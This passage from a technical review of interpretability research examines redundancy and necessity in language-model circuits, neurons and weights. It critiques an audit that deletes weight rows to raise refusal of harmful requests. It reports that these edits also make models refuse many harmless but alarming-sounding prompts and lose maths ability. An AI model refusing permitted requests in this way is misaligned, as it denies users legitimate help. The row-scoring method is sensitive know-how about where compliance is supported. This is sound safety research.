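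Searching for important connections twice, once in each direction of transplant, distinguishes OR, AND and ADDER gates. The first search corrupts connections in a healthy run and misses some or all of the OR inputs. The second restores connections in a corrupted run and finds them, so a connection that only the second search finds belongs to an OR gate. AND inputs show the reverse pattern, and both searches find ADDER inputs.

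Chen and colleagues checked this on the name task in GPT-2 small by deleting either one or two inputs to the same component. For OR gates, deleting one input had little effect. For AND gates, deleting one did about as much damage as deleting two, and for ADDER gates, deleting a second input clearly added to the damage. The inputs to an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same known function, which suggests that they were interchangeable. The inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions.

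A circuit can pass a test of sufficiency and fail a test of necessity because the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs only one input from each OR gate. If researchers delete that circuit from the full model, the inputs they left out remain and can still activate the gates. Circuits that Chen and colleagues found by combining both searches did more damage when deleted than circuits of the same size from the first search alone.

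OR gates also make circuits less repeatable, because the search may keep a different alternative each time it runs. With one search method and circuits of 5,000 connections, two circuits from the first search alone differed, on average, by about 510 more connections than two from the combined search.

The gate labels depend on both searches returning about the same number of connections. If the first returns many more, some ADDER inputs will be mislabelled as AND inputs. The proportions of the three gate types also varied with the search method, so the results don't show how common OR gates are in GPT-2 small.

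### Six neurons for "an"

The clearest example of partial redundancy comes from Llama-3.1-8B. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched ten million prompts for groups of MLP neurons that repeatedly had high attribution scores together. It then intervened on each group on new prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after.

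One group consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", deleting the six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while deleting six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues then kept the six, along with four neurons that are important for many kinds of text, and deleted the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, which gave a median divergence of only 0.053. The group is therefore necessary, and it is sufficient within its six layers when attention and the other 26 layers are left intact.

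Deleting every neuron in the six layers except the four general ones gave a median of 3.15, less than the 4.99 from deleting only the six neurons. Deleting the other neurons as well may do less damage because some of them normally push towards different words.

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts to see whether each neuron mattered. They kept the other MLP neurons in the six layers off throughout, except for the four general ones.

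| Neurons kept from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | about 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the behaviour when it is the only one left, yet removing it from the full group has almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". The neurons contribute unequally, and several combinations of them are enough to produce the behaviour.

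A group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe", behaves very differently. Removing just one of them, in layer 23, raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the other six could not replace it. But the test also turned off all the other MLP neurons in those layers except the general ones, so the intact model might cope better with the loss.

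Shilov and colleagues looked only for groups that were both necessary and sufficient. A group with good backups elsewhere would fail their necessity test, so we can't tell from the groups they found how often such backups exist. Those groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts.

### Keeping or omitting fine-tuned parts

After a model is fine-tuned, the same two tests can show which of the changes it needs. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied RankLLaMA-7B, a version of Llama 2 trained to rank passages by their relevance to a search query. Its training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small update for each weight matrix.

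Perlman and colleagues either kept the attention updates from fine-tuning in only one part of the model or removed them from only that part. Removing an update left the original weights in place. The test therefore measures the value of fine-tuning a part rather than the value of the part itself, so a layer that needed no update may still be indispensable.

Perlman and colleagues measured ranking quality with NDCG, which is 1 when the relevant passage always comes first. Fine-tuning raised it from 0.199 to 0.911, a gain of 0.712. Keeping only the attention updates in six consecutive layers within layers 10 to 18 raised NDCG by more than 0.4 over the original model. Omitting updates from this region also did the most damage. In other regions, updates helped when kept alone but made little difference when omitted, which they interpret as redundancy.

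The choice of baseline in the "keep" test weakens this inference. All the edited models retained the updates to their MLP blocks, but the original model they were compared with had none, so each gain includes whatever the MLP updates contributed. This could explain why, for most attention layers, keeping only that layer's attention update gave nearly the same improvement. A model with the MLP updates but no attention updates would be a better baseline. The "omit" test doesn't have this problem, because both models it compares have the MLP updates.

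### Many random subsets can learn the same task

Researchers can also choose which weights training can change. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, did this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model receives a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct. They trained only a random 1% of the weights in small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights. The other 99% kept their original values, and the models still used them.

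Nearly all of 20 random subsets, each containing 1% of the weights, matched or beat full training on tests of mathematics and of sorting names when only that subset was trained. The overlap between any two subsets, measured as shared weights divided by all the weights in either subset, was about 0.005. Chance predicts this overlap, since two such subsets share 0.01% of the weights and together cover 1.99%, but it is surprising that such different subsets worked. Performance stayed close to that of full training down to about 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%.

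Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that each training step needs to move the model in only a few directions, which many different subsets of weights can produce. In one of the smaller models they estimated about 44 such directions, compared with 4.9 million trainable weights in a 1% subset. Location still mattered somewhat, because restricting the 1% to the first or last layer worked less well than spreading it at random. Training only a random subset of weights also collapsed more often than training all of them.

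Training a subset of weights can be enough to learn a behaviour even if that subset can't produce the behaviour alone. Suppose a model's output is w₁ + w₂, both weights start at 1, and the target is 3. Training only w₁ gives 2 + 1, and training only w₂ gives 1 + 2. Training either weight is enough to reach 3, but the trained weight gives only 2 if the other is set to zero. The random subsets likewise relied on the 99% of weights that did not change.

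The example also shows that a weight can be necessary even if another weight could have served instead. After training w₁ alone, resetting it to 1 undoes everything the model learned, but training w₂ instead could have had the same effect. Similarly, separate sets of rows can each change how often a model refuses requests when they are deleted.

### A small core in a large circuit

The opposite pattern also occurs. A behaviour can need a large set of connections to work alone but fail when very few are removed. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models distinguish people from inanimate causes. A model should favour words like "engineer" after "The bridge was inspected by the" and words like "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the". They scored each model by how much it preferred, on average, about 400 to 450 nouns for people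 over a similar number of inanimate nouns.

They ranked the connections between components with a version of integrated gradients, then ran the "flooded" sentence while restoring the highest-ranked connections to their values from the "inspected" sentence. Faithfulness is the fraction of the difference between the two scores that this restores, like the sufficiency measure for singular and plural verbs described earlier. They chose the smallest circuit they tested that had a faithfulness of at least 0.85. It contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and about 7 to 13% in the other models.

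To test necessity, they replaced only the 20 highest-ranked connections with their values from the other sentence. They compared the result with that of replacing sets of 20 connections from ranks 21 to 200.

| Model | Connections in the sufficient circuit | Faithfulness without the top 20 | Faithfulness without the most damaging other 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.712 |
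| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.583 |

Removing other highly ranked connections, as a control, did far less damage. This is strong evidence that the top 20 are especially important, but it doesn't show that they store the distinction between people and things. One of the highest-ranked connections in these models runs from the input to the first MLP block, which contributes little directly to the final choice of noun. Punzo and colleagues think this block prepares information about the verb for later layers. Without that information, the rest of the circuit couldn't distinguish "inspected" from "flooded".

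The replacement was also spoofing, because it made the connections carry signals from the wrong verb. A backup component would have had to overcome those signals as well as provide the right ones. Replacing the connections with their average values would interfere less.

Punzo and colleagues also searched for backup circuits. After removing the top 20 connections, they ranked the rest again, but no new circuit had a faithfulness above 0.057. This adds little to the first result, because the whole model without those 20 connections had already scored between 0.014 and 0.056, and any backup that took over automatically would have raised that score. They acknowledge that a different measure or a much larger set of connections might still reveal a backup.

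### What to delete after a null result

If deleting the top-ranked set changes nothing, the set may be unused, but the experiments above show several ways it could still be contributing. The measurement may also be too coarse to detect the effect. For example, removing GPT-2's name movers reduces the margin between the names, but accuracy would not change on any sentence where "Mary" still came first.

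Further deletions can narrow down the possibilities:

| Next test | Result that reveals redundancy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the set together with each other component in turn | The joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages | Behaviours with more than one spare backup |
| Delete larger and larger sets | The damage stays low, then rises much faster than for matched random sets | Which components were interchangeable |
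| Delete the set and all its suspected backups | The behaviour fails, although it survives the loss of either group alone | Backups that nobody suspected |
| Delete the set and hold later components at their original outputs | The behaviour fails, so changes in those components had rescued it | Duplicates that did not need to change |

The neurons for "an" illustrate the first test. Removing either the layer 5 neuron or the layer 14 neuron alone raised the KL divergence by about 0.01 at most. Removing both raised it by 0.59, far more than the two separate increases combined. The divergence reached 2.20 after three removals and 4.56 after all six.

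Researchers should compare changes in loss rather than perplexity when they look for redundancy. If two unrelated deletions each added 1 to the loss, either one alone would raise perplexity from 10 to 27, but both together would raise it to 74, which would make them look as if they interacted.

Searching from a known starting set takes far fewer measurements than testing every pair of heads. Gong and colleagues' method starts from the three name movers and needs two measurements for each of GPT-2 small's other 141 heads, plus two shared ones. That makes 284 measurements, compared with 10,296 pairs. But the method depends on the starting set, and it can miss backups that have backups of their own. If any one of heads A, B and C is enough for a behaviour, deleting A and B leaves C, and deleting A and C leaves B, so neither B nor C appears to matter until the experimenter deletes all three.

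Backups also make the bottom of a relevance ranking harder to interpret. Eswar and colleagues deleted the 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's rows that integrated gradients ranked lowest, and perplexity rose only modestly. The top-ranked rows were still in place, so some of the deleted rows may have been backups for them. An experimenter could check this by deleting a few top-ranked rows, too few to make the model collapse, and then scoring the remaining rows again. Any row that rises sharply in the new ranking is a candidate backup, which the experimenter can test by deleting it once with those top rows in place and once with them removed.

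## Deleting rows to change refusal: many effective edits, no unique location

In the second half of their audit, Eswar and colleagues deleted rows to make models refuse more harmful requests, choosing the rows with either LRP or integrated gradients. The two methods picked almost entirely different rows, yet both edits worked. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal "lives in a redundant subspace". Whether this follows depends on what the deleted rows did in the intact model.

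### Scoring rows for refusal

Before a model writes the first token of its answer, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Eswar and colleagues listed up to 40 ways to begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", and up to 40 ways to begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". Their algorithm computes a refusal margin:

m = average logit of the refusal openings − average logit of the compliance openings.

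(Their main text uses the highest logit in each group instead of the average.) They then score the rows as follows:

1. Use LRP or integrated gradients to measure how much each row contributed to m on each prompt. A negative contribution means that the row favoured compliance.
2. Keep only the negative contributions and average their sizes, once over harmful prompts and once over matched benign prompts.
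3. Convert each average to a percentile rank within the row's layer, from 0 to 1.
4. Subtract the benign rank from the harmful rank to get the contrast.
5. Subtract λ times the row's rank for predicting Wikipedia text, where λ sets the strength of this penalty.
6. Delete the k% of rows with the highest scores.

Three invented rows show the effect of each subtraction, with λ = 0.5:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
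|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on harmful prompts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rank on benign prompts | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Contrast | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Rank for ordinary text | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Row 2 has a small contrast because it promotes compliance with almost any request. Row 3 has the largest contrast, but the model needs it for ordinary text, so row 1 is deleted first. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B with 2% of rows deleted, raising the penalty weight λ from 0.3 to 0.5 improved both perplexity, from 21 to 13, and refusal of hateful requests, from 70.4% to 81.4%.

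The score therefore finds rows that favour *compliance* with harmful requests. It doesn't locate the rows that produce refusals, which stay in the model.

### Prompts and settings

The prompts come from Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. They took 1,300 everyday instructions and rewrote each one to involve hate speech, crime planning, sexual content, health consultation or legal opinions. The originals serve as the benign prompts. The audit calls the five domains hate, crime, adult, medical and legal, and treats them all as harmful. But requests for medical or legal advice are often harmless, and Lee and colleagues note that medical advice is essential in a medical chatbot, so more refusals in these two domains do not clearly improve safety.

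Eswar and colleagues scored the rows on 64 pairs of harmful and benign prompts, then tested each edited model on 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts. They used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and the three Llama models. A small classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or not.

For each edit, they tried 36 combinations of λ and k, with k mostly between 0.5% and 10%. Among those that left the model refusing at most 10% of benign prompts and with a perplexity of at most 100, they kept the one that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts. They apparently chose it using the test prompts, which would make the reported rates slightly too high. This bias is probably small compared with the gains, because sampling error with 500 prompts is at most about 4 percentage points either way.

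### More refusals

The table gives the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused after each edit, with the share of rows deleted in brackets.

| Domain | LRP | Integrated gradients | Consensus | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 82.4% (2%) | 84.4% (0.5%) | 84.6% (1%) | 38.4% (1%) |
| Crime | 90.8% (2%) | 83.8% (0.5%) | 94.8% (2%) | 29.8% (0.5%) |
| Adult | 48.6% (1%) | 54.4% (0.5%) | 53.4% (1%) | 5.4% (1%) |
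| Medical | 74.2% (10%) | 57.6% (1%) | 79.8% (10%) | 12.0% (2%) |
| Legal | 48.0% (10%) | 54.0% (1%) | 38.2% (7.5%) | 6.6% (2%) |

The unedited model refused 48.8% of the hate prompts and 2.4% of the legal ones. Deleting the rows chosen by the three attribution selectors raised refusal on hate and crime prompts to between 82% and 95%. These edited models refused at most 8% of benign prompts, and their perplexity stayed between 13 and 15. Only the integrated gradients edit for adult prompts exceeded the 10% limit on benign refusals, at 18%.

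Deleting rows chosen by mean activation had the opposite effect, lowering refusal on hate prompts to 12.4%. Mean activation measures only the size of a row's output, not whether the row promotes compliance or refusal. The result shows that deleting rows doesn't automatically increase refusal.

### Random rows from the same layers

Eswar and colleagues checked whether the choice of rows mattered by running their layer-matched control on LRP's edits to Llama-3.1-8B, with three sets of random rows per domain. They evaluated LRP's edits again, so its refusal rates differ slightly from those above.

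| Domain | Rows deleted | LRP's rows | Random rows, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The largest gap, on medical prompts, is weak evidence. Deleting a random 10% of rows from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B raised its perplexity from 10.6 to more than 20,000, and a model this badly damaged could hardly write a recognisable refusal. The audit doesn't report perplexity for its random-deletion controls, but the legal control's refusal rate of 0.5% is below the unedited model's 2.4%, which suggests similar damage.

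The comparison on adult prompts is fairer because it involved only 1% of the rows, and the control's refusal rate was close to the unedited model's rate of about 6%. Even so, unlike LRP's edit, the control ignores the contrast between harmful and benign prompts and doesn't spare rows that matter for ordinary text. A stricter control would delete random rows from the same layers that also matter about as much for ordinary text.

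### Costs and limits

The edited models refused few benign prompts, but those prompts were everyday instructions that didn't sound harmful. OR-Bench-Hard contains 1,000 harmless prompts that do sound harmful. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B refused about 30% of these, and the attribution edits raised this to between 57% and 88%. LRP's edit for hate raised refusal by about 48 percentage points on these harmless prompts, compared with 34 on hateful prompts. The two sets of prompts cover different subjects, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the edit seems to make the model refuse largely according to how alarming a request sounds.

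Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also fell. The unedited model solved 51.0%, while the models edited for hate and crime solved between 17% and 29%. The random edits for these domains left accuracy even lower, at 8% or less, so mathematical ability seems to be easily damaged by deletion in general.

LRP's edits for medical and legal prompts ruined the model. It solved no mathematics problems, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68% to about 23%, roughly what guessing would give. Eswar and colleagues attribute this to the number of rows that must be deleted for these domains, whichever method selects them. Their own results for integrated gradients contradict this. Deleting only the 1% of rows selected by that method produced refusal rates of 57.6% for medical prompts and 54.0% for legal ones, with a perplexity of 13. MMLU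 accuracy fell by 9 points for medical and 19 for legal, which are substantial losses but much smaller than the drop of about 45 points under LRP.

The audit relies on a single classifier to recognise refusals. The paper also acknowledges that both the score and the classifier respond to typical refusal openings, so a model that had learned only to start its answers like refusals could pass. In response, it points out that the edits also work on SorryBench, a separate set of harmful prompts in 45 categories. After the attribution edits for hate and crime, Llama-3.1-8B refused 76 to 98% of these prompts.

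This reply is weak because random deletion did nearly as well, with refusal rates of 78% after the hate edit and 84% after the crime edit. Integrated gradients reached 80% and 76%. Each edit was also evidently tested only on prompts from its own domain. Before editing, Llama-3.2-3B refused 70% of the SorryBench prompts in the hate comparison and 20% in the medical one, so the two comparisons must have used different prompts. Having people read a sample of answers would be a more direct check of whether the models were really refusing.

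### Why the best selector varies

On the two smaller Llama models, integrated gradients produced more refusals than LRP in nine of ten comparisons. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each method produced more refusals in about half of the comparisons. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. On Qwen3-8B's medical prompts, for example, LRP led by 66.6% to 66.2%, a difference of two prompts out of 500.

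Eswar and colleagues attribute the differences to where each method's rows are. Among the 1% of rows with the strongest contrast on hate prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, 44% of LRP's were in the last third of the layers, while 40% of those from integrated gradients were in the first third. In Qwen3-8B, both methods' rows were concentrated in early layers, LRP's more strongly. They argue that a selection method works best when its rows are in the layers that determine whether that model refuses. Deleting rows in early layers can have larger effects because more layers build on the result, but it also affects benign prompts more.

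The explanation is plausible but untested. The audit reports these depths only for the two larger models, where neither method performed clearly better. It omits them for the smaller models, where integrated gradients clearly performed better. A direct test would restrict both methods to the same layers of a small Llama model. If depth explains the difference, most of the advantage of integrated gradients should disappear.

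### How different the two sets are

In all four models and five domains, the top 1% of rows under LRP and the top 1% under integrated gradients overlap by only 3 to 6%. This figure is the Jaccard index J, the number of rows the two sets share divided by the number of rows that appear in at least one of them.

The paper describes the overlap as 3 to 6 shared rows out of every 100 top-ranked rows, which is too low. For two sets of equal size with Jaccard index J, the shared fraction of each set is 2J/(1 + J), or about 6 to 11% here. For hate prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, the two sets of 13,763 rows share about 1,500, compared with about 138 expected by chance. These shared rows could cause much of both edits' effect, and the audit doesn't test them separately.

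The overlap also compares the top 1% of each ranking, not the rows each edit deleted. The two edits did not both delete exactly 1% of the rows in any of the 20 combinations of model and domain. For hate prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, LRP's edit deleted 2% of the rows and the other deleted 0.5%.

The selected rows depend heavily on the method used to select them. On Qwen3-8B, LRP's top rows for hate and for crime overlap by 44.5%, while the top rows that LRP and integrated gradients select for hate overlap by 4.9%. Treating either method's set for hate as the single location of the model's response to hateful requests would therefore be misleading.

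The type of matrix doesn't precisely locate refusal either. The audit describes refusal as concentrated in the MLP blocks because 77.6% of LRP's top rows in Llama-3.1-8B are in the matrices that lead into them. This concentration is real but modest, since those matrices contain two-thirds of all rows and a random selection would have about 67% there.

Low overlap between two sets doesn't show whether they have the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in Pythia models that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its own circuits were interchangeable and found that they were not.

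### Spare copies or several points of failure

Eswar and colleagues infer redundancy because either of two very different deletions is enough to increase refusal. They do not claim that either set is necessary or unique. They cite Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), who found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that several independent directions in a model's activations govern refusal.

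But the deleted rows favoured compliance, so any redundancy would have to be among the parts that support compliance. If those parts duplicated each other, deleting one set would change little because the other could take over, as with the backup heads in GPT-2. This is the "A or B" wiring described at the start, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also uses it as a minimal example of two sufficient pathways.

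The audit instead found that deleting either set made models comply less, as happens when a process has several points of failure. Cutting a garden hose near the tap or near the nozzle stops water from reaching the end, because there is no second hose to carry it. Similarly, LRP's later rows and integrated gradients' earlier rows in Llama-3.1-8B could belong to one pathway that supports compliance. Depth can't fully explain why the two sets overlap so little, because the overlap is just as low on Qwen3-8B, where both methods favour early layers.

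Deleting both sets together would help distinguish between the explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts, not results from the audit. Let A and B be the two sets, and suppose that an increase of 4 in the refusal margin m is enough to change the answer.

| Explanation | Delete A, keep B | Delete B, keep A | Delete both | Delete only the shared rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare copies | 0 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
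| One pathway, two points of failure | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Separate contributions that add up | +4 | +4 | +8 | about 0 |
| The shared rows do the work | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |

"Keep" here means leaving that set and the rest of the model in place, so the audit already includes the tests in the first two columns. Both edits increased refusal, so neither set is a perfect spare copy of the other. They could still be partial copies, in which case each deletion would have some effect, but deleting both would have more than the sum of the two effects.

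The test should measure m as well as the refusal rate, because a rate that is already above 80% has little room to rise. Deleting both sets removes more rows than deleting one, so the control should delete one set plus enough random rows to match the total.

Each edit also provides some evidence of necessity, because a model that starts to refuse a request after the deletion needed the deleted rows, taken together, to comply. Two sets of rows that barely overlap can both be necessary in this sense. The disclaimer still applies to the refusals themselves.

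### How close the model was to refusing

Additive contributions from separate rows would also explain why so many different edits work. If many rows each favour compliance a little, and their total only just outweighs the tendency to refuse, then removing any large enough group makes the model refuse. The groups need not duplicate each other or lie on a single pathway.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found this pattern in small models answering two-step questions. One question asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a run that asks only for the main character can change the model's answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. The effects were nearly additive, although a subset's effect was on average about 20% smaller than the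 sum of its neurons' separate effects.

In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group made the model prefer the wrong answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin between the right and wrong answers was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

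Many deletions can change an answer when its margin is narrow. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that when the margin is wide enough to protect a model's decisions from small errors, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce those decisions.

Research on steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations instead of deleting weights, also suggests that different interventions can act on one shared decision. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 vectors from different kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech or declining an incomplete request. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, but adding any of them made the model refuse harmful and benign prompts more often in much the same way, and the refusals differed mainly in style. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that in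 Llama-3.2-3B, a circuit identified for one refusal vector accounted for most of the effect of another.

The audit's edits can't show how much the margin m matters, because their settings maximise refusals instead of finding the smallest deletion that works. An experimenter could record m for each prompt in the unedited model, then delete rows in small steps until the answer changes. If many different edits succeed because the model is already close to refusing, small deletions from either ranking should change its answers to prompts with m near zero. Prompts with a wide margin should need much larger deletions, and fewer separate sets of rows should work.

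## Necessary but not specific: parts that every task needs

When deleting a part stops a behaviour, the part may produce that behaviour, or the whole system may depend on the part. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed how easy it is to confuse the two, even in a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the 6502, the processor in an early Atari games console, deleted its transistors one at a time, and checked after each deletion whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall still ran.

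According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to the games, while removing any one of another 1,560 kept all three games from loading. An experimenter who tested only Donkey Kong would have found that it needed all 1,560, and might have mistaken them for a mechanism specific to Donkey Kong.

Some deletions stopped just one game, presumably because its program relied on an operation that the others could do without. The deleted transistors were not specific to that game. Each game is a program on a cartridge, and a transistor does the same simple job whichever program is running. Jonas and Kording conclude that many methods from neuroscience, "when used naïvely", fail to give a meaningful understanding of the chip. The chip was designed by hand, so it isn't evidence of how language models organise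 their abilities, but inferring what a part does from the effects of damaging it is equally risky in both.

### Single weights that a whole model needs

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, also found that setting one particular weight in Llama-7B to zero ruined the model, while zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights did little harm.

| Weights set to zero | Mean accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
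|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| The "super weight" | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 largest others | 69.2% | 6.1 |

Accuracy fell on all seven tasks, so the weight is necessary but not specific to any of them.

The super weight is in the output matrix of an early MLP block. It multiplies an input that is already large, which adds an enormous number to the residual stream. This number keeps the same size and position through the later layers, whatever the prompt, so it can't carry information about a particular prompt, but it does affect predictions in general. Removing the weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a comma about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

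Losing the enormous number causes only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the number, the model regained about 42% of the lost accuracy.

If a most-relevant-first deletion happened to include a super weight, the model could collapse even if the other deleted rows contributed nothing. To check whether this happened in Eswar and colleagues' audit, an experimenter could keep any rows that contain super weights and delete the rest of the top 5%.

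Finding these weights takes more than looking for large ones. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed and confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. In five other models, they zeroed two of the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. This test shows only that size is a poor guide, which is not enough to support their conclusion that the phenomenon is not universal. Yu and colleagues had found super weights by looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of each MLP block's output matrix, and the one in Llama-7B was not the model's largest weight.

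Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether important weights are good ones to train. They trained only selected weights of OLMo-1B on science questions with four possible answers.

| Weights trained | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7% |
| "Super weights" | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Random weights in the matrices leading out of MLP blocks | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| LoRA update to the same matrices | 1.31 million | 68.8% |

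Training the supposedly crucial super weights reduced the model to chance performance, as did training just 100 of them. A LoRA update to the attention matrices alone reached 66.9%, so the model could learn the task without any change to the super weights, the ones it most depended on.

The experiment is weaker evidence about super weights than its labels suggest. Yu and colleagues listed only two in OLMo-1B, so at least 98 of the weights in the smallest set were not super weights and were apparently chosen for their size. It is still unknown whether training the two super weights alone would cause the collapse. The result for random weights also comes from a single run.

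Larger units can be just as critical. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts are pivotal to the model's processing.

### Circuits that damage one another's tasks

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits that are necessary for a task are also specific to it. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion weights and six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions, choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, picking the colour of an object described in a passage, and answering easy and hard science questions. For each model and task they:

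1. scored every attention head and MLP block on 1,000 examples and kept the top 10% for each example;
2. defined the task's circuit as the components that they had kept for at least half of the examples;
3. zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples;
4. repeated step 3 with a random set from outside the circuit, then with the circuits of the other five tasks.

They then did the same for individual MLP neurons. Throughout, they used two scoring methods: EAP-IG, a version of integrated gradients, and RelP, which is based on LRP. The random set gives the measure of necessity defined at the start. The other tasks' circuits give a second measure:

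specificity gap = accuracy drop from deleting the task's own circuit − mean drop from deleting the other five.

If removing a task's own circuit lowers its score by 60 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is 5. The table gives averages over models and tasks, except in the last column, which gives a median. "Recurrence" is the share of an example's top 10% that belongs to the task's circuit.

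| Units and scoring method | Necessity | Specificity gap | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

For heads and MLP blocks, deleting another task's circuit hurt a task about as much as deleting its own circuit. Replacing outputs with their averages instead of zeros gave similar gaps, of 1.6 and 6.9 points, so the use of zeros doesn't explain the result. The RelP average combines a gap of about 13 points in the two Gemma models with a gap close to zero in the other three.

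The necessity of 0.56 is hard to interpret. Li and Subramani say the random set has the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit and comes entirely from outside it. But the EAP-IG circuits contain more than half of each model's MLP blocks, so too few remain to make such a set. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, leaving only two. The random set they actually removed must have had fewer MLP blocks than the circuit or included some of the circuit's own.

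The specificity gap depends on the size of the circuits, not on that control. If two circuits both contain nearly every MLP block, deleting either will ruin performance on both tasks. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

They also separated the components that two circuits share from those that belong to only one. Deleting the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. When the components exclusive to addition were deleted, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. For each remaining task, deleting its exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

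All six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of those heads puts about three-quarters of its attention on the marker at the beginning of the text, which carries no information about the task. Li and Subramani acknowledge that this sharing may be a real feature of the model rather than a failure of the method, since a model could reuse the same operations for many purposes. In that case the circuits are worth studying, but not as explanations of a single task.

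Neurons gave the opposite result. Deleting a task's own neurons did far more damage than deleting another task's, but few neurons ranked highly from one example to the next. Circuit size complicates this comparison too. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits ranged from about 170 neurons for the hard science questions to about 6,900 for the colour task, so the colour circuit may look specific partly because it is the largest. Size can't explain the result for addition. Deleting its roughly 850 neurons damaged addition more than deleting the other circuits did, although those were on average almost three times as large.

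Recurrence alone can mislead, as in the name task, where deleting the neuron circuit didn't change accuracy. Li and Subramani looked more closely at Gemma 2 2B using features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network learns to pick out. Deleting the 256 features that recurred across sentences left accuracy at 100%, but deleting each sentence's own top features made the right name more than 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentences' template, while the features that select the name differ from one sentence to another.

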